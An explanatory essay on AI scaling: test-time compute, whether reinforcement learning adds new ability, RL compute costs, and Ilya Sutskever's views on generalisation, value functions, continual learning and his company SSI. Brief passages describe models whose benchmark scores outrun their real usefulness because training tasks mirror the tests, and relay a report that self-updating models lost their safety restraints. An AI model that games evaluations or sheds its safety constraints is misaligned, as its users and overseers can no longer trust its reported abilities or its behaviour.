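A model that spends more compute on each answer can sometimes beat a much larger one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger that answered only once. They used 500 competition mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the smaller model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. The smaller model could revise its answers repeatedly, or search using a second model that scored each step. Choosing the method to suit the difficulty gave the same accuracy as picking the best of many attempts, with as little as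 a quarter of the compute.

For a fair comparison, both models had to use the same total compute, including pretraining. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and to run. Since training takes about three times as many operations per token as answering, the smaller model can spend

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its usual compute on answers, where R is the number of tokens it will generate in use divided by the number in its training set. Snell and colleagues tested three values of R. With M at 14, an R of 0.16 lets the smaller model use about 258 times its usual compute, an R of 0.79 about 63 times, and an R of 22 only about 16 times. The more people use a model, the less it can spend on each of them.

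The smaller model generally won on easy and medium questions, or when R was low. The larger model won on hard questions and under heavy use. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped very little. The comparison may favor the smaller model, because the larger one was trained on no more text and got no extra attempts. Later methods produced more extreme results. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters, its search guided by a separate scoring model, beat one with 405 billion on a similar set of problems. But school competition problems have short answers and draw on a limited set of facts, and a small model with no knowledge of a subject cannot recover it by searching.

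Test-time compute also favours small, overtrained models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* by fitting scaling laws to 106 small models and optimising model size, amount of training text and number of attempts together.

### Does RL add ability?

Yue and colleagues tested whether RL creates new ability by giving base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem. They used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and ran similar tests on programming and visual reasoning. With one attempt, the RL-trained models were clearly better, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one RL run,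 success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. They also tested a distilled model, trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so their method can detect new ability.

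A model can have an ability in this sense and still be too unreliable to use. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, so it completes the whole task in about 0.003% of attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 99.9%, the model will complete the task about 90% of the time. Measured by pass@k with enough attempts, RL would have added no new ability, but users would have a model that usually completes a task it almost always failed before.

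Yue and colleagues left open whether longer RL would change their result. ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model never solved in any number of attempts tried. Two papers from 2026 have findings that fall between these results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right after it. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, though longer training did add modest gains in reasoning. In *Select and Improve*, models that had learned to solve arithmetic problems only forwards stopped improving at about 60% on harder problems, and those that had learned only backwards stopped at about 50%. A model that had learned both ways did better,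 because RL taught it which to choose.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained their models on chess, which let them follow the effect of RL move by move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also raised correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it reinforced some wrong moves too. A move with a 4% probability already has a better than even chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts, so even the gains on hard puzzles are partly compatible with Yue's view.

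Short RL runs seem mainly to make existing abilities reliable, while longer runs seem to add something new. These experiments all used models far smaller than the leading ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that more RL has let leading models complete long tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of test-time compute.

### How the gains divide, and what they cost

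In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the effect of RL from that of longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He measured how far the older model fell below the newer one's trend at the same answer length, attributed that gap to RL, and attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning. If 3.7 Sonnet began from a better base model, the true effect of RL would be smaller than he estimates.

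| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier estimated the split at about half and half. Ord's shares are higher partly because he accounted for the newer model writing about twice as much as the older one even with its reasoning mode off. Neither split fully separates the two contributions, because RL also taught the model to use chains of thought up to 30 times as long.

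Fewer estimates include pretraining. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 88% of the best model's score on a broad exam to training compute, up from 77% in an earlier period, but its data end with GPT-4.5, before reasoning models became dominant. Ivanov's more relevant finding is that better base models account for roughly half of recent progress among open reasoning models.

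Ord worries more about how much compute RL needs. From o1's charts and later OpenAI releases, he concludes that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in test-time compute. At first, developers could scale up RL without adding much to total training compute because they started with so little of it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, as Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. But Grok 4 appears to have used about as much for RL as for pretraining, judging by a chart that xAI showed in July 2025. At that ratio, a tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

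Ord calculates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more RL compute. He assumes that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth a thousandfold increase in test-time compute, citing Jones and Epoch AI. But Jones's rate is 15-fold for each tenfold increase in training, which compounds to only 225-fold. Using that rate would lower Ord's million to about 50,000, which is still far out of reach.

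Epoch AI replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because it rests on a few data points and unlabelled axes, and that better algorithms and training tasks have probably improved the returns since. It also expects the burden of long answers to be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Newer models have since far surpassed that score. Falling prices address the complaint about cost better than the one about RL's returns, since a developer at the frontier always pays the initial price.

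### What a better base model adds

Khatri and colleagues provide better data on those returns, from experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that success under RL follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the RL compute, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. Many popular refinements changed only the speed of improvement, but others changed A. For example, calculating one layer of the network at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

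A larger model also raised the performance ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, reports that the larger of two models matched and then surpassed the smaller, 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds a similar pattern across many public models, with the best score developers reach after post-training rising steadily with the compute behind the model.

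Shen and colleagues pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, then applied RL to 36 combinations of model size and pretraining budget. A lower pretraining loss predicted a better score after RL, and the correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute grew. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster during RL. They found the same pattern when they trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text.

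Their fitted law also gives the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL's share rises with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, and the rest goes to pretraining at close to the Chinchilla ratio. These percentages may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger and are trained on more than chess, and xAI evidently chose a higher share for RL. But in these experiments, the best use of a larger budget was to increase both pretraining and RL, because each unit of RL compute achieved more on a better base model.

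## What does Sutskever expect to come after pretraining?

Sutskever expects the next big advance to come from models that learn more like people do. He has not presented test-time compute as the answer, although he had reason to promote it, since, according to NVIDIA's (2026) profile of his company, he led the research behind o1.

### Superintelligence in the 2024 talk

Sutskever closed his NeurIPS talk by forecasting superintelligence, by which he meant systems that differ in kind from today's models. He said the field was obviously heading there, though The Star's *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024) noted that some disagree. As quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on superintelligence*, he began the forecast by saying he could not explain how language models could have superhuman test scores yet be strangely unreliable and easily confused.

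Sutskever said future systems would be real agents, reason, understand things from limited data and be self-aware. Of these, only reasoning has much to do with test-time compute, and he warned that the more a system reasons, the harder it is to predict. In CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he said deep learning had been predictable because it mostly copied human intuition, the processing a brain does in a tenth of a second. A system that reasons can work through millions of options and settle on one that nobody expected, as AlphaGo did when its play surprised experts.

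Learning from limited data matters more to his argument about pretraining, because a model that needed far less text would not run short of it. But he told the audience he was not saying how or when this would happen, according to CEOInterviews.

### A return to research

He gave a fuller explanation a year later in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025. Sutskever divided the field's recent history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, when people tried many ideas, and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, when they scaled up one recipe. Companies liked that recipe because it was a safe investment. More compute and data would reliably produce a better model, while research might produce nothing. He said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

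Sutskever was sure that 100 times the scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. That is roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so he doubted that one more step of that size would be enough. He gave no calculation to support this.

Sutskever agreed that laboratories had moved from scaling pretraining to scaling RL, and he repeated talk on Twitter that they now spent more compute on RL than on pretraining. He would not call this scaling, because long rollouts use a great deal of compute and each one teaches the model rather little. He asked whether developers could use their compute more productively. Ord's estimates also suggest that RL yields poor returns.

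He was also lukewarm about self-play, which he had promoted in 2017. It appealed to him because it improves models using compute and no data. But competing agents learn mainly to negotiate, strategise and handle conflict, and he now considers that set of skills too narrow. He thinks the idea has survived in another form, in which one model is rewarded for finding mistakes in another's work.

### Two students of programming

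Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem is that models generalise far worse than people, meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to situations unlike their training. He asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and generate variations on them.

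He used this to explain the puzzle from his 2024 talk. Developers choose which tasks to use for RL, and he suspects that they draw, perhaps without meaning to, on the tests they want a new model to do well on. If the model also generalises poorly, its scores will rise faster than its usefulness. His example was a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the programmer complains about that one, it brings back the first.

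Patel suggested that pretraining might be much like the first student's 10,000 hours of practice, involving a great deal of data but not necessarily generalising better than RL. Sutskever replied that pretraining's main strengths are the huge quantity of data and not having to think hard about which data to include. He added that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of that data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. As a rough estimate, a teenager who has heard or read 30,000 words a day for 15 years has met about 160 million words. The largest training sets with published sizes in 2024 held some 50,000 times as much. The improved methods that Kim and colleagues tested, on an amount of text similar to the teenager's, reduced the data needed by a factor of five. The comparison is unfair to models in one respect, because the word count leaves out the teenager's 15 years of seeing,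 touching and moving.

Evolution might explain the difference instead. People may see and move well because their ancestors needed to for hundreds of millions of years, and a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours starts with excellent vision. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He argues that if people still learn these subjects quickly and reliably, they must have a better general method of learning. That is a reasonable inference about people, but evolution could have taken a very long time to produce the general method too, and the argument doesn't show that it is simple enough for a laboratory to find.

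### A signal before the attempt ends

Sutskever gave one concrete example of more productive training, the value function. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, developers score an attempt only at the end, perhaps after hundreds of thousands of steps, and apply that score to every step. The model learns nothing until the attempt is over, and a poor early decision in a successful attempt gets the same reward as the good ones.

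A value function estimates, partway through, how well the attempt is going. In chess, a player who loses a piece need not finish the game to know that something went wrong. Let V(t) be the estimated chance of success after t steps. The work done between step s and step t can then earn a score of

V(t) − V(s)

without waiting for the end. Suppose a model working on a proof has an estimated 40% chance of success when it chooses an approach. After a thousand steps it finds that the approach leads nowhere, and the estimate falls to 5%. The difference, −0.35, goes back to the decision made a thousand steps earlier, and the model becomes less likely to choose that approach in similar situations. It learns this even if it later finds another route and solves the problem.

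The difficulty is estimating whether a line of reasoning is promising. Patel cited DeepSeek's R1 paper, which suggested that possible lines of reasoning are too varied for a model to learn this. A wrong idea can also be a useful step if the model identifies why it is wrong and backtracks. Sutskever said the paper's suggestion showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He fully expected developers to use value functions, if they weren't already doing so.

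Sutskever thinks people have an unusually robust value function. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once how badly it is going, without an instructor's score. He also described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever tentatively suggests that emotions are part of how people judge their choices, and that evolution built them in. He also said that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly, and he does not present value functions as the missing principle.

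### Learning after release

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use a document that a user gives it during a conversation, but it loses that information when the conversation ends, as Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) explains. Sutskever wants systems that keep learning from their work, an ability researchers call continual learning.

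Sutskever argued that the word "pretraining" had misled people about the goal. More pretraining makes a model better at nearly everything, so developers imagined a finished system that could already do every job. No person can do that, because people start with a foundation of skills, lack a huge amount of knowledge, and learn each job by doing it. He compared the superintelligence he has in mind to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who goes on to become a programmer or a doctor, and said its release would involve a period of trial and error. Patel pointed out that copies working in many jobs could pool what they learned, which people cannot do, so together they might become superintelligent even if no copy improved its own design. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible in that case but would not say how rapid.

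Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that they would continue to improve without becoming what he was looking for. Many listeners evidently heard only that the methods would peter out. He clarified on X that scaling them would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

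### Safe Superintelligence's research

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), exists to pursue this different approach. It had raised $3 billion when Patel interviewed him, and Patel noted that OpenAI was thought to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that researchers don't need the largest computers to show that a new idea works. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel replied that people were convinced by the transformer only as they tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

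In July 2026 he moved to that stage. Nvidia announced on the 27th that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to its new Vera Rubin systems, which would increase SSI's compute tenfold. The investment was reportedly $5 billion (eWeek, *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment*, 2026). "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. This is consistent with what he had told Patel, since he had always allowed that building the best system takes much more compute than testing an idea. Nvidia also said it was given "rare access" to the research before investing. Its engineers can judge such work well, but Nvidia profits when SSI buys its chips, so the investment is weak evidence that the research is good.

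SSI has published nothing that would let others judge its work. The forecasting site FutureSearch reported in *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) that SSI had released no model, product or paper by 14 November 2026. The site gave a 5% chance of any release or public demonstration before the end of the year.

In August, Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, then posted that he had access to the most important new model of the year, without naming it. On the same day, the commentator Andrew Curran wrote that a lesser-known laboratory had made a breakthrough in continual learning, but 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that he called his information unverified. Globes relayed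 speculation that SSI's model could update its parameters while reading a document, and said that earlier attempts at this had made models lose information or their safety restraints. No release followed, and Casado may have been describing another company's model.

### Is he right that something is missing?

Sutskever will not say what his proposed principle is, so outsiders cannot test it. He told Patel that he had many opinions on how to make models learn as people do, but that not all ideas in the field could be discussed freely. He cites human learning as evidence that it can be done, but admitted that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce.

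He also has a large financial stake in the claim. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts SSI's value at $32 billion, and investors would value a company without a product that highly only if they thought existing methods were missing something. He says he refused Meta's offer to buy the company, which suggests that he believes the claim but isn't evidence that the method works.

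Sutskever's forecast is also hard to prove wrong. He expects current methods to keep improving while something important is still missing, and almost any new result fits that forecast, at least until somebody says what the missing thing would let a model do. The clearest candidate is continual learning. A real test would be whether a model could learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience and retain what it had learned.

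The example of the two bugs is now out of date. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a project of about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. A model that regularly swapped one bug for another could not have finished. Still, this kind of translation suits a model well, because the old program shows what the new one should do and mistakes are relatively easy to detect.

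Mathematics is a harder case for Sutskever. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). We wouldn't expect a student who had only memorised contest techniques to do that, so the comparison with the first student understates what heavy training can achieve. But this doesn't show that Claude learns efficiently. A program can check proofs, so a developer can give a model far more practice than any mathematician could get in a lifetime.

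This is the best argument for Sutskever's view. A high score, or even a famous proof, shows what a model can do after training, but not how much training it needed. To compare how well people and models learn, a researcher would have to give both the same small amount of material on a subject new to them, then test them on problems unlike the examples. The 2026 evidence on everyday usefulness is much weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. That is one user's impression of one model, and a poor choice of RL tasks could explain it as easily as a missing principle of learning.
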